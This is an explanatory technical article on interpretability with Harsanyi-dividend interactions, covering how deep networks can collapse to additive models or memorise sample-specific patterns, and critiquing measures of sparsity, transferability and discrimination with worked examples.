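# When deep networks fail to learn transferable concepts: collapse to linear models and other degenerate cases

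## Interactions between inputs and the two kinds of failure

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through many layers of arithmetic. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers that control this arithmetic, until the outputs fit a set of examples. A reader can learn very little from the trained weights about which patterns in the input the network relies on, so interpretability research tries to recover those patterns by other means.

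One approach in that research is to hide parts of an input, measure how the output changes, and use the measurements to compute a set of *interactions*. An interaction is an effect on the output that appears only when every part in a given set is present. If a face classifier's score rises by some amount only when the eyes, nose and mouth are all visible, that amount is the effect of an interaction among the three. Interactions that recur in other pictures of faces, and in other networks trained for the same task, are reasonable candidates for what people loosely call the concepts a network has learned.

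Most of this work, and most of the direct evidence on where it fails, comes from a group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University led by Quanshi Zhang. In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, Li and Zhang (2023) found recurring interactions in networks trained on tables, images and 3D shapes. They also described three situations in which such interactions fail to form: wrong labels, noisy inputs, and tasks with a shortcut solution. A network may then end up close to a linear model, which adds a separate contribution for each part of the input, or it may have many interactions that are specific to single samples and don't consistently indicate any class. Distinguishing these two outcomes requires some technical tools.

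### Masking and baseline values

The method explains a single number, v(x), for each input x. For a classifier, Zhang's group usually sets v(x) to the log odds of the true class, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability the network gives that class. The log odds are zero when p = 0.5.

The researcher then divides the input into n *input variables*, such as the columns of a table, the words of a sentence or the regions of an image, each of which can be kept or masked. Masking a variable means replacing it with a *baseline value* that stands for its absence. Li and Zhang used the variable's mean over all samples for tables and most images, and zero for handwritten digits. For 3D point clouds they used the centre of the cloud, so a masked wheel shrinks to a point in the middle of the motorbike. In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang,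 Ren and Lou (2026) mask a word in a language model by replacing its embedding (the vector that represents it inside the network) with a fixed baseline vector.

An input with n variables has 2ⁿ masked samples, including the intact input and the fully masked one. Ten variables give 1,024 samples, and 25 give more than 33 million. When Zhang and colleagues needed every masked sample of an image they had cut into 25 blocks, they first merged the blocks into 13 variables. The variables in these studies are therefore coarse: nine facial parts, nine pieces of a motorbike, ten words or phrases of a prompt.

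### The Harsanyi dividend

Write v(x_T), or v(T) for short, for the output when only the variables in the set T are kept. The effect of the interaction among the variables in a set S is then

I(S) = Σ over T⊆S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(x_T),

where |S| is the number of variables in S, also called the *order* of the interaction. In words: take the output with all of S present, subtract the outputs with one member missing, add back those with two missing, and so on. What remains is the part of the output that no smaller set accounts for. The formula comes from John Harsanyi's work of 1963 on cooperative games, where it measures the extra payoff that a coalition of players earns beyond what its sub-coalitions earn, and it carries the name *Harsanyi dividend*. Mathematicians know it as the Möbius transform.

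For two variables, the formula has four terms: the joint output, minus each separate output, plus the output with both variables masked. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) gives the formula for the general case. Two networks could differ in their joint output alone.

| Variables kept | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| first only | 1 | 1 |
| second only | 2 | 2 |
| both | 3 | 6 |
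| interaction | 3 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 0 | 6 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 3 |

Network A adds the contributions of two variables. Network B does the same, but adds 3 more when both variables are present. A method that gives each variable a single score would obscure this difference. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) derives that the Shapley value, a widely used score of this kind, averages the interactions that contain a variable, with weights inversely proportional to their order. In Network B, it splits the 3 equally and gives the variables scores of 2.5 and 3.5. A purely additive network with contributions of 2.5 and 3.5 would get the same scores.

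Li and Zhang give the example "he is a green hand", in which "green hand" means a beginner. Neither word has that meaning alone. A network that has learned the idiom should show an effect for the set {green, hand} that pushes its output towards "beginner", and masking either word should remove that effect.

In a small network trained to detect positive sentiment, the word "too" in the sentence "It is not too fast and not too slow" had a measured effect of −3.33, and the first "not too" had an effect of +6.49. These effects are easy to interpret as grammar. In OPT-1.3B, a language model, the set {1642, in, village, Newton} lowered the score of the next word "Abbot" by 0.71, and it is hard to say what concept, if any, this set represents.

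The effects also depend on the baseline, even when the function and the input stay the same. Suppose a function multiplies two inputs and both equal 1. With a baseline of 0, the four outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so each variable alone has no effect and the interaction is 1. With a baseline of −1, the outputs are 1, −1, −1 and 1, so each variable alone has an effect of −2 and the interaction is 4. In *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) started with baselines at mean values and adjusted them within a narrow range so that fewer interactions had noticeable effects. They also called the best choice of baseline an open problem.

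### Why the effects always add up

The property that this literature advertises most is *universal matching*. For every masked sample, the effects of all the sets still fully present sum to the network's output:

v(x_S) = Σ over T⊆S of I(T).

In Network B the sum for the intact input is 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, and with the second variable masked it is 0 + 1 = 1. The leading zero is the effect of the empty set, which equals the output with everything masked. (Some papers subtract that output first and add it back at the end. Nothing else changes.)

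The equation holds for any function on sets, so it is no evidence that the interactions describe the network correctly. One can compute the dividends from the smallest sets upwards, with each I(S) equal to v(S) minus the dividends of all the smaller sets inside S. The dividends therefore always sum to v(S). *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) restates the general result that any function on sets has such an expansion. Even if the outputs for all 1,024 masked samples were random numbers, the dividends would still sum to them exactly.

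Ren and colleagues compared explanation methods by the average squared gap between a network's outputs on masked samples and the outputs each explanation implies. On a network trained on census data, the gap was 55.6 for Shapley values and about 8.5 × 10⁻¹² for the dividends. The comparison does show that a single score per variable loses information. But the dividends' gap is only rounding error, because they match the network's outputs by mathematical identity, whatever the network has learned.

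An approximate version of the property is informative because random outputs do not satisfy it. An explanation is *sparse* if a few *salient* interactions, those whose absolute effect exceeds a set threshold, reproduce the outputs almost as well as all 2ⁿ do. *Learning to Understand* (2024) uses the same coefficients, which it calls the Möbius transform. It also treats sparsity as the condition that makes them practical to compute, and reports sparsity in many real-world functions.

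### OR interactions

The dividend describes AND relations, in which every member of the set must be present, so it represents some patterns poorly. Suppose a film review contains the words "boring" and "disappointing", and either word alone lowers the score by 2, but both together also lower it by 2, since one complaint is enough. The dividend is then −2 for each word and +2 for the pair. The +2 corrects for double counting and does not mean that the pair is favourable.

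Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, therefore added OR interactions, which take effect as soon as any member of the set is present:

I_or(S) = −Σ over T⊆S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(x_{N∖T}),

where N is the set of all variables and S is not empty. Apart from the sign, this is the AND formula with masked and unmasked exchanged. It describes the film review with a single effect of −2 for the pair and nothing else.

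In practice the group splits the output into two parts, explains one with AND interactions and the other with OR interactions, and searches for the split that minimizes the sum of the absolute effects. Every possible split satisfies the matching equation, so the equation cannot determine which one to use. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, showed how much the extracted interactions can vary as a result. They ran the search twice on the same language network, BERT, with the same input but different starting points, and kept the 100 strongest interactions each time. Only 21 per cent overlapped.

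In 2026, Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of search on networks ranging from image classifiers to language models with 14 billion parameters. The 100 largest effects reproduced the networks' outputs on all masked samples with an R² (the share of variance explained) of about 0.997. That 100 effects were enough is a real finding about these networks, since most of them had roughly 2,000 candidates. But the search favours sparse answers, and Chen's result means that a sparse answer need not be the only one.

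### Learned knowledge or a rewriting

Li and Zhang ask whether the interactions found by their own group's method are knowledge that the network has extracted from its training data or "just a mathematical game without clear meanings", a change of notation that would work equally well on dice rolls.

Li and Zhang decided by looking for properties that the algebra does not guarantee. Each sample should need only a few interactions. Other samples of the same class should yield largely the same ones, and so should other networks trained for the same task. An interaction should also have *discrimination power*, meaning that it usually pushes samples of one class in the same direction, either towards that class or away from it. There is no reason to expect a mere rewriting to have any of these properties, but a pattern that the network really uses for, say, motorbikes ought to have all of them.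 Li and Zhang measured each property and found that most of their networks did well. They did not claim a proof, and doubted that a general one exists.

In this literature, *transferability* means that interactions recur across samples and networks. The term has little to do with transfer learning, in which engineers take weights trained on one task as the starting point for another, because no second task is involved. Chen and colleagues, for instance, count an interaction as transferable when it is salient in each of several networks trained for the same task and given the same input. The networks may have different architectures and share no weights.

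A network can fall short in two ways, and they look quite different from the inside.

In a *collapse to a linear model*, the effects of sets with two or more variables nearly vanish, so the output is close to a sum of separate contributions, as in Network A. In the other failure, the network has many interactions among several variables, but a set that is salient in one sample is not salient in the next, or is salient in both with opposite signs. Such interactions neither transfer nor discriminate. They describe how the network handles individual samples, roughly as one would expect if it had memorised them.

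Universal matching holds exactly in both cases, so it can't detect either failure. The four requirements catch the second failure but can miss the first. For example, a classifier that adds up the blueness of each image region uses very few effects. The same regions may matter in every picture and in every network trained on the same data, and they may always push towards the same class. This classifier could score well on Li and Zhang's criteria without using any interactions between regions. To detect a collapse, Li and Zhang had to measure separately how much of the total effect comes from sets of several variables.

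### Three meanings of "linear"

The phrase "collapse to a linear model" invites a misunderstanding, because at least three different properties go by the name "linear".

Interactions can detect additivity over the masked parts. Under additivity, the output for every set S equals v(∅) plus one fixed contribution for each variable in S, and every interaction of order two or higher is zero.

Linearity in the raw inputs is a stricter condition than additivity over masked parts. A linear function has the form b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, as in linear regression. Any such function is also additive over masked parts, because masking variable i changes the output by the same amount regardless of which other variables are present.

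A function can be linear in its weights without being linear in its inputs. For example, w·x₁x₂ is linear in its weight w, but with baselines of zero its whole output is an interaction between the two inputs. Some proofs about training concern networks that are linear in their weights, and these networks can still be highly non-linear in their inputs.

The first two senses differ for x₁² + x₂², which has no interaction between its inputs but is not linear, since doubling x₁ multiplies its contribution by four. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 4, with baselines of zero, the function outputs 0 with both inputs at baseline, 9 with only x₁ present, 16 with only x₂ present, and 25 with both present. The interaction is therefore 25 − 9 − 16 + 0 = 0. It is zero for any other baselines too, because every square appears twice with opposite signs. By contrast, (x₁ + x₂)² outputs 49 with both inputs present and has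 an interaction of 24, which equals the cross term 2x₁x₂.

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) prove the general version in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*. A Taylor expansion writes a function as a sum of powers and products of its variables' distances from their baselines. The dividend of a set of two or more variables is the sum of the terms that involve all of those variables and no others. A term in x₁ alone therefore never counts as an interaction, however nonlinear it is.

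Additivity also depends on which quantity one explains. Suppose the outputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 of Network A are log odds. The corresponding probabilities are about 0.50, 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95, and the interaction between the two variables on that scale is −0.16. Li and Zhang mention that other researchers decompose the probability or the training loss, so a network that looks additive in one analysis could show interactions in another. The choice of sample also matters. The product x₁x₂ has no interaction on an input where x₂ equals its baseline, so a zero on one sample is only weak evidence that the function is additive.

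For images, an additive model can be far from linear. In the face experiments, each input variable was a whole facial part, such as the mouth or the left eye. A network could run a detector with many non-linear layers on each of the nine parts, then add the scores. It would show no interactions, yet no linear regression on pixels could imitate it. Splitting the mouth into left and right halves might reveal a large interaction, because processing that had been inside one variable would now involve two. A reported collapse therefore means that the network combines nothing across the chosen parts, but it doesn't show how much processing happens within them. Li and Zhang repeated one analysis using superpixels, small patches that an algorithm groups by similarity, instead of hand-drawn facial parts. The interactions were still sparse, and some covered recognisable things such as both eyes, but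 the analysis still couldn't show what the network computed inside a single patch.

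## Measures of linearity, transferability and discrimination

Universal matching can detect neither failure, so Li and Zhang defined a set of scores and computed them for networks with accuracies between 95.7 and 100 per cent. These were small fully connected networks for two tabular datasets (final tic-tac-toe positions and wifi signal strengths from four rooms), convolutional networks for images of faces, birds and handwritten digits, and PointNet and PointNet++, which classify 3D point clouds.

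A score of 0.8 means little until one knows what random interactions and a linear model would score. Li and Zhang gave a random baseline for only one of their measures, but simple arithmetic is enough to calculate the others.

### Which effects count as salient

Li and Zhang call an interaction salient in a sample if its absolute effect exceeds 5 per cent of the largest absolute effect in that sample. By this rule, their networks had about 20 to 80 salient interactions per sample. An image with nine parts has 512 possible sets of parts, so most sets had almost no effect.

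Because the cutoff is relative, it moves with the strongest effect. If the largest effect in a sample is 10, interactions with effects above 0.5 count. If further training raises that largest effect to 100 and leaves the others unchanged, the cutoff rises to 5, and an interaction with an effect of 4 no longer counts, even though the network computes it as before. A network with one dominant simple feature will therefore look sparser, and closer to linear, than it would under a fixed cutoff.

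In 2026 Zhang and colleagues used one cutoff for all of a network's samples, set at 2 per cent of the average gap between its outputs on the intact and fully masked inputs. The average number of salient interactions ranged from 10.2 to 79.1, depending on the network. These counts aren't comparable with the similar range from 2023, because the cutoffs differ and the later counts come from the search for sparse AND and OR effects, which tolerated an error up to the cutoff on each masked output.

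### Recurrence across samples

To measure transfer between samples, Li and Zhang build a dictionary D_k for a class. It holds the k interactions that are salient in the most samples. Its coverage is

ρ(k) = average over samples x of |D_k ∩ Ω_x| / |Ω_x|,

where Ω_x is the set of salient interactions in sample x. If a motorbike has 40 salient interactions and the dictionary contains 30 of them, that sample contributes 0.75.

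For this measurement, Li and Zhang raised the salience cutoff to 10 per cent and found that dictionaries of 30 to 100 interactions usually covered more than 60 to 80 per cent of the salient interactions. At the original 5 per cent cutoff, the same coverage required 40 to 150. Zhang and colleagues later measured coverage with nine parts per sample and found that 100 interactions covered 83.0 per cent in a ResNet-50 that detects eyeglasses in photographs of faces, and 68.7 per cent in PointNet on motorbikes.

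Some coverage arises by chance. Nine parts allow 1,024 AND and OR effects. Suppose each sample had 50 salient effects, picked at random and independently of the other samples. A dictionary of 100 effects fixed in advance would cover about 10 per cent of them. D_k would cover more, because it holds the most frequent effects in the same samples used to score it, and some effects recur often by chance. With 100 samples, as for motorbikes, an effect would be salient about 4.9 times on average, but the 100 most frequent effects would be salient about 9 times each, so the dictionary would cover about 18 per cent. With 50 samples, as for faces, it would cover about 22 per cent. The observed figures are far higher.

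Small tables are a different matter. The wifi data come from a public archive at the University of California, Irvine (UCI), and UCI's *Wireless Indoor Localization* (2017) lists seven signal strengths. Seven variables have only 128 subsets, so 100 subsets picked blindly would cover 78 per cent of any salient set on average. Coverage of 60 to 80 per cent with 100 interactions would be no achievement on this dataset. With 30 interactions it would be, because chance then gives only 23 per cent. (If AND and OR effects count separately, the candidates double and these chance levels halve.)

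Coverage also depends on how narrowly the researcher defines the class. X can win at tic-tac-toe in eight ways, and a network that detects three in a row would need a different triple for each. Li and Zhang used only positions in which X holds the whole middle row, so all of their samples shared the same winning pattern. The same network might need a much larger dictionary for all of X's wins.

### Agreement between networks

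For two networks given the same input, with salient sets Ω₁ and Ω₂, the overlap is

γ = |Ω₁ ∩ Ω₂| / |Ω₁|,

the share of the first network's salient interactions that are also salient in the second. Li and Zhang compared networks that had different random starting weights, and also networks with different architectures. They held the cutoff for the second network at 5 per cent and raised it for the first from 5 to 30 per cent.

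γ rose from about 0.5 for the full list of interactions to 0.95 for the strongest. It rose from 0.56 to 0.96 for two VGG-16 networks trained on digits, and from 0.61 to 0.95 for two VGG-13 networks. Nearly all of the strongest interactions in one network were therefore at least weakly salient in the other, compared with only a little more than half of the full list. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it, raised the values for the full list slightly, to 0.62 and 0.66.

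Li and Zhang measured only one chance level, finding that random sets of the same sizes usually overlapped by less than 0.05. This figure suits some datasets better than others, because the expected overlap of random sets equals the size of Ω₂ divided by the number of possible interactions, which depends on the number of variables. If the second network has 25 salient interactions, the expected overlap is 0.05 for nine variables but 0.20 for seven.

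A fairer baseline would also match the number of variables in each set. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), from UC Berkeley and independent of the Shanghai group, reports that most interactions in networks that process language involve fewer than five variables, even when the input has hundreds. Few small sets are possible, so random selections of them overlap more. Nine variables, for example, have only 45 sets with one or two members. If two networks each had 30 salient interactions, all with one or two variables, random choice would give a γ of 30/45, or 0.67. The values near 0.95 would exceed such a baseline, but the values of 0.56 and 0.61 for the full lists might not.

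The formula also treats the two networks asymmetrically. If 400 of 512 sets are salient in the second network, γ will be about 0.78 whatever the first network has learned. This matters for networks with many weak, sample-specific interactions, which are the ones suspected of failing to learn transferable concepts. A symmetric ratio, with the union of the two networks' salient sets in the denominator, would avoid this problem. γ also does not require the two effects to have the same sign, so an interaction that supports a class in one network and opposes it in the other still counts as shared.

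Zhang and colleagues tightened the condition for language models. They counted an AND interaction as shared only if it was salient in both models with the same sign, and they reported shares of the total effect at each order. They compared Qwen2.5-7B with a DeepSeek model of 8 billion parameters, and Phi-4 with a DeepSeek model of 14 billion. In both pairs, the overlap was greatest for single words or phrases and for pairs of them. Sets of eight to ten were so rare that Zhang and colleagues drew no strong conclusion about them. For each prompt, they explained the next word that both models ranked first. This agreement on the answer probably makes agreement on the interactions more likely.

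### Consistent direction

To score discrimination power, take the samples of one class in which S is salient, and let m⁺ be the number with a positive effect and m⁻ the number with a negative one. Then

β(S) = max(m⁺, m⁻) / (m⁺ + m⁻).

In the five motorbikes Li and Zhang displayed, the set {light, front wheel, mid frame} always raised PointNet's score for "motorbike", so β over these five is 1. The set {handle, front wheel, front frame} usually lowered the score, and β treats consistent decreases the same as consistent increases. Li and Zhang then averaged β over all interactions, weighting each by the share of samples in which it was salient. The average was usually above 0.8.

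The lower end of the β scale is misleading. β can't fall below 0.5, and an interaction that is salient in only one sample gets a β of 1 because there are no other signs to compare. If positive and negative signs were equally likely and independent across samples, the expected β would be 0.75 for two occurrences, 0.69 for five, 0.62 for ten and 0.54 for a hundred.

Weighting by frequency reduces the influence of rare interactions without removing it. Ten interactions that occur once each have the same total weight as one that occurs ten times. A network with only these eleven interactions and random signs would average 0.81, which is as good as Li and Zhang's ordinary networks. This mixture is extreme, but in the earlier example, with 50 random effects out of 1,024 in each of 100 samples, random signs still give an average of about 0.68. That is a more sensible floor than 0.5, and it is not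 very far below 0.8. Li and Zhang also plotted β separately for rare and frequent interactions, which is safer to interpret because a β of 0.8 for an interaction that is salient in most of 100 samples is very unlikely to be luck.

### A linear model put through the tests

A model whose log odds are a constant plus a separate contribution from each of nine parts is an example of collapse in its purest form.

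At most nine non-empty sets have any effect in a linear model with nine parts, so it is sparser than any network Li and Zhang tested. A dictionary of nine interactions covers all the salient ones in every sample, so ρ(9) = 1. If two such models both rely on all nine parts, γ is also 1.

The discrimination power of a linear model depends on the data. In a linear model of tabular data, with each variable's overall mean as its baseline, the effect of variable i is wᵢ(xᵢ − mean of xᵢ), where wᵢ is a fixed weight. The effect has the same sign throughout a class only if all the class's values of xᵢ lie on one side of the overall mean. If those values follow a bell curve centred one standard deviation above that mean, the effect has the same sign in 84 per cent of samples, and β is about 0.84. At half a standard deviation, β is about 0.69. Dropping effects near zero, as the salience cutoff does,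 raises both figures. A linear model that classifies well will rely on variables that separate the classes, so it will mostly discriminate too.

These high scores are not mistakes, because a linear model can learn regularities that hold across samples and networks. Only Li and Zhang's separate measure of collapse exposes the model:

κ = average over samples x of (Σ |I(S)| over salient S with |S| > 2) / (Σ |I(S)| over all salient S).

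κ is exactly zero for the additive model. Li and Zhang reported it for bird classifiers, in an experiment where colour alone was enough for the task.

### Pairs and small deviations

Li and Zhang describe κ as the relative strength of interactions "consisting of multiple variables", but the condition |S| > 2 leaves out pairs, so a non-linear network can have a κ of zero. The standard example is exclusive or, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two variables is present and 0 otherwise. Its dividends are 1 for each variable and −2 for the pair, so κ is zero even though no linear model can compute the function.

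Lowering the condition to |S| ≥ 2 fixes this. The share of salient effect in sets of two or more is then 0.5 for both exclusive or (2/4) and Network B (3/6, from effects of 1, 2 and 3), and still zero for an additive function.

A second check, which does not use dividends, is to fit the best additive model to the outputs on masked samples and compute R², the share of the outputs' variance that the model explains. For Network B, the best additive model has weights of 2.5 and 3.5 and misses each of the four outputs by 0.75, which gives an R² of 0.89. For exclusive or, the best additive model always predicts 0.5, which gives an R² of 0. An additive model is therefore nearly adequate for Network B and useless for exclusive or, although the two functions have the same share of effect in pairs.

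| Function | κ | Share in sets of two or more | R² of the best additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A (purely additive) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Network B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.89 |
| Exclusive or of two variables | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 if three variables are all present, else 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.43 |

The last row shows that R² also needs careful interpretation. The function is a pure interaction, so no variable has any effect alone, but an additive model still fits it partly because outputs tend to be higher when more of the three variables are present. For a pure AND of k variables, the additive R² is k/(2ᵏ − 1), which is 0.67 for two variables and 0.16 for five, so an additive R² of 0.67 doesn't mean that a network is two-thirds linear.

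Dividends can also be misleading in the opposite direction, making an almost additive network appear to have many interactions. A dividend of order k adds and subtracts 2ᵏ outputs, so small irregularities in those outputs accumulate. For example, if nine variables each contribute 10 to an additive network, every masked output might deviate from the exact sum by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. The dividend of a set of six variables combines 64 outputs, so it has a standard deviation of 0.8, which is above the salience cutoff of 0.5. These deviations would make more than 150 sets count as salient, and κ would be about 0.6, even though an additive model would explain over 99.9 per cent of the variance.

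Real networks don't add independent noise to each masked output, so the example illustrates the risk of amplification but doesn't estimate its size. Kang and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm based on the same dividends fails in practice because of this amplification. Li and Zhang's measurements are consistent with it. When they altered digit images adversarially, the sensitivity of the effects rose from 0.81 for single variables to 14.89 for sets of six. The 2026 extraction method is less vulnerable because it accepts small errors on masked outputs. In the example with nine contributions of 10, its tolerance would be 2 per cent of 90, or 1.8, which is far larger than the deviations.

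The best evidence of a collapse is a share near zero for sets of two or more, together with an additive R² near one. If only one of these holds, the outputs on masked samples need a closer look.

### Additive fits to large networks

The Berkeley group has fitted additive models to much larger inputs than the Shanghai experiments allow. Kang and colleagues begin with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". An additive explanation of a sentiment classifier gives "never" and "fails" positive scores because each helps cancel the other in this sentence. An explanation with interactions assigns the positive effect to the pair.

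One method keeps a small number of interactions between input variables and predicts the model's outputs from them. Each explanation was scored by its R² on 10,000 random masks per sample, using a sentiment classifier and a language model that answered questions about texts. For long inputs, the explanation with interactions was up to 20 per cent more accurate than the best method that gives each variable a single score.

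In a follow-up, *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) varied the number of masked samples in this comparison. They used film reviews and text passages of 256 to 512 words, articles of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images with 60 to 85 patches and words. Their additive baseline was the LASSO, a linear regression that penalizes large weights. Their own method first trains an ensemble of decision trees to imitate the network's outputs on masked inputs, then extracts the interactions from the trees. On average, it predicted the outputs 15 to 25 per cent better than additive methods. It kept improving with more masked samples, while the LASSO levelled off. A shortage of data would have limited both methods, so the plateau suggests that the outputs contain structure no additive model can capture.

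The test for linearity requires the best additive fit. Butler and colleagues cite the earlier finding that SHAP, a common method for estimating Shapley values, can have a negative R² on these tasks, meaning that it predicts worse than a constant. A poor score for SHAP is not evidence of non-linearity, because SHAP doesn't choose its values to fit random masks.

About 200 interactions were enough to preserve the accuracy of the full explanation on reviews and captioned images. For each of the strongest interactions, Butler and colleagues removed one member at a time and found that the remaining set was also among the strongest more than 80 per cent of the time.

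Part of this pattern may come from the notation. The Berkeley group uses Fourier coefficients instead of Harsanyi dividends. Fourier coefficients describe a function by whether an even or odd number of the variables in each set are masked, and they don't amplify noise. But a pure AND of three variables, which has only one non-zero dividend, has eight Fourier coefficients of equal size, because every subset automatically gets one, including the empty set.

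The two kinds of measurement also use different inputs. A random mask on a 256-word review leaves about 128 words, give or take a few dozen, so an additive fit describes how the network handles half-deleted text. The dividend of a pair uses only outputs with at most two variables visible. A network could be nearly additive on one kind of input and not on the other, and neither kind is close to the intact input that people usually want explained.

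*The twin peaks of learning neural networks* (2024) studies a related single-number summary, the mean dimension. This is the average order of a function's interactions, with each order weighted by the variance it explains in the function's Fourier expansion. An additive function has a mean dimension of 1, Network B has about 1.11, and exclusive or has 2. The paper uses a version with independent random binary inputs, which is convenient to analyse but does not directly measure behaviour on real photographs or sentences.

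### Dependence on the chosen output

All of these scores, including R², depend on which quantity is explained, as the interaction in Network A did. The change can also go the other way. Suppose a logistic regression has log odds of −4 with two variables masked, −1 with only one present, and 2 with both. The interaction on the log odds is 2 + 1 + 1 − 4 = 0, as it must be for a linear model. The corresponding probabilities are 0.018, 0.269, 0.269 and 0.881, and their interaction is 0.36, which is larger than the effect of either variable alone (0.25).

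The curve that converts log odds into probabilities produces this interaction. The curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, so the second variable changes the probability more once the first has moved the output off the flat part. In Network A, the interaction on probabilities was negative because the outputs approach the flat upper end. The same additive mechanism can therefore appear as cooperation or redundancy, depending on where the sample lies on the curve.

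Log odds solve the problem only when there are two classes. A network typically computes one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The log odds of class 1 are z₁ − log(e^(z₂) + e^(z₃) + …), where the z's are the logits. Even if every logit is linear in the inputs, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is not.

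An example with three classes shows this. Suppose z₁ stays at 0, the first variable adds 3 to z₂, and the second adds 3 to z₃. The log odds of class 1 are −0.693 with both variables masked, −3.049 with either one present, and −3.693 with both. The interaction is −3.693 + 3.049 + 3.049 − 0.693 = 1.71, even though the model is linear up to its last step. It arises because once another class is much more probable than class 1, raising the logit of a third class lowers the log odds of class 1 by less.

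With more than two classes, softmax alone should produce some interaction on the log odds, so non-zero interactions don't refute a collapse to a linear model. This applies to the wifi table, which has four classes, to the image networks of 2026, which chose among a thousand, and to language models, which choose among the many thousands of entries in their vocabulary. Li and Zhang's bird experiment avoids this problem because it has two classes.

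Explaining a single logit, which Zhang and colleagues mention as an alternative, removes the softmax. But adding the same quantity to every logit changes no probability, so a logit may contain interactions that don't affect any prediction. The difference between two logits equals log(pₐ/p_b), the log ratio of the two classes' probabilities. It avoids both problems because it is additive for every linear softmax model and a common shift cancels out. However, the researcher must choose a second class for comparison, and the answer may vary with that choice.

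The Berkeley results should be interpreted with the same caution. For the two question-answering tasks, Butler and colleagues explained the original answer's perplexity, the exponential of its average loss per word. Contributions that add up in the loss multiply in the perplexity, so an additive model of perplexity can fail even if the network is additive on a logarithmic scale. On the film reviews, however, they explained a logit, and the LASSO also levelled off.

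### Non-linearity inside the network

Another approach examines the network's internal operations without masking anything. Many networks use the activation function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network is *piecewise linear*, meaning that it divides the input space into regions and applies a different linear formula in each. One can count the regions along a path through the data, but *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022) found that their density grows steadily with the size of the network, and concluded that it is an unsuitable proxy for the complexity of what a trained network computes. The count ignores how much neighbouring formulas differ, so a change in slope from 1 to 1.001 adds a region just as a change from 1 to −1 does.

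Bouniot, Redko and colleagues (2023), in *From Alexnet to Transformers*, measure the departure from linearity itself, one activation function at a time. They record the values X that enter the function on real data and the values Y that leave it. Next they compute the affine map T (a linear map plus a constant) that would best carry the distribution of X onto that of Y, under the assumption that both are bell-shaped. The remaining mismatch gives the *affinity score*

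1 − W₂(T(X), Y) / √(2 tr Σ_Y),

where W₂ is the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far one distribution must move to become another, and tr Σ_Y is the total variance of Y. A score of 1 means that the function acts linearly on the data, and 0 is maximal non-linearity. The score depends on the values a function receives as well as on its shape. A ReLU that happens to receive only positive numbers changes nothing and scores 1.

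Bouniot and colleagues computed the scores for well-known image classifiers on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. From AlexNet in 2012 until 2020, the activation functions in successful architectures tended to become more linear. Vision transformers, which arrived in 2020, reversed this trend and were the most non-linear networks in the comparison. Residual connections, which let a layer's input bypass the layer, produced a distinct cluster of nearly linear activation functions in ResNets.

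They considered R² from a linear regression as a simpler alternative to the affinity score but rejected it, partly because it has no lower bound. The correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.48 in ResNets to 0.85 in DenseNets. The missing lower bound matters less for additive fits to masked outputs. A least-squares fit with a constant has an R² between 0 and 1 on the samples used for fitting, and a negative R² on new masks means that the fit has failed to generalize.

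The affinity score has a more basic limitation for detecting collapse, because it describes individual activation functions rather than the map from input to output. ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x for every x, so two non-linear units can add up to a linear function. The additive face classifier with a separate detector for each part also relies on non-linear units. Both networks would have low affinity scores and no interactions. Scores of 1 throughout a fully connected network would show that it acts as an affine map on the data. That inference fails for a transformer, because attention multiplies quantities that each depend on the input, and the affinity score does not measure those products.

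## Experiments with wrong labels and noisy inputs

Li and Zhang tested what happens to interactions when the training data are corrupted. They used the wifi data, in which seven signal strengths indicate one of four rooms, and trained a fresh copy of the same small network on each corrupted version. The network had five fully connected layers, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer. It classified 97.75 per cent of samples correctly on the clean data.

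### Random labels in the wifi data

For the label experiment, Li and Zhang gave random labels to a share r of the training samples, for several values of r. On samples from the fourth room, they then computed the coverage ρ for dictionaries of several sizes and the average discrimination power β. Both scores fell as r grew. They plotted the results as curves and described them in the text without numbers, writing that under significant label noise the dictionary explained "much fewer concepts".

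The share r may overstate how many labels are wrong. If the random labels come from all four rooms, a quarter of them will be correct by chance, so an r of 0.4 makes only 30 per cent of the labels wrong.

Li and Zhang propose memorisation as the explanation. A wrongly labelled sample looks like its correctly labelled neighbours, so no pattern it shares with them can produce the wrong label. The network has to find something peculiar to that sample.

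A simplified case shows how fitting a wrong label would appear in the dividends. Suppose a network gives log odds of 5 for room 4 throughout a cluster of samples from that room, and one sample in the cluster is labelled room 1. To fit that label, the network could add a narrow dip around the sample, lowering the log odds to −5 there but leaving them at 5 just beside it. Masking any of the seven signals replaces it with the dataset's mean, which moves the sample out of the dip. The dip therefore changes only the output with all seven signals present. As a result, the sample's dividend for the full set falls by 10, while its other dividends and those of its neighbours stay the same.

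If one signal already equals its mean, masking it has no effect, and the −10 appears in the set of the other six signals instead. Two mislabelled samples can therefore produce effects in different sets, in which case the effects transfer poorly from one sample to the other.

With only seven variables, though, just eight sets have six or more members, so many unrelated dips would fall into the same set with the same negative sign. Because ρ and β depend on which columns an interaction involves and not on the values in those columns, these dips would count as one recurring, discriminating interaction. The simplest form of memorisation could therefore go undetected on this dataset. The decline that Li and Zhang observed probably reflects messier changes spread over many smaller sets.

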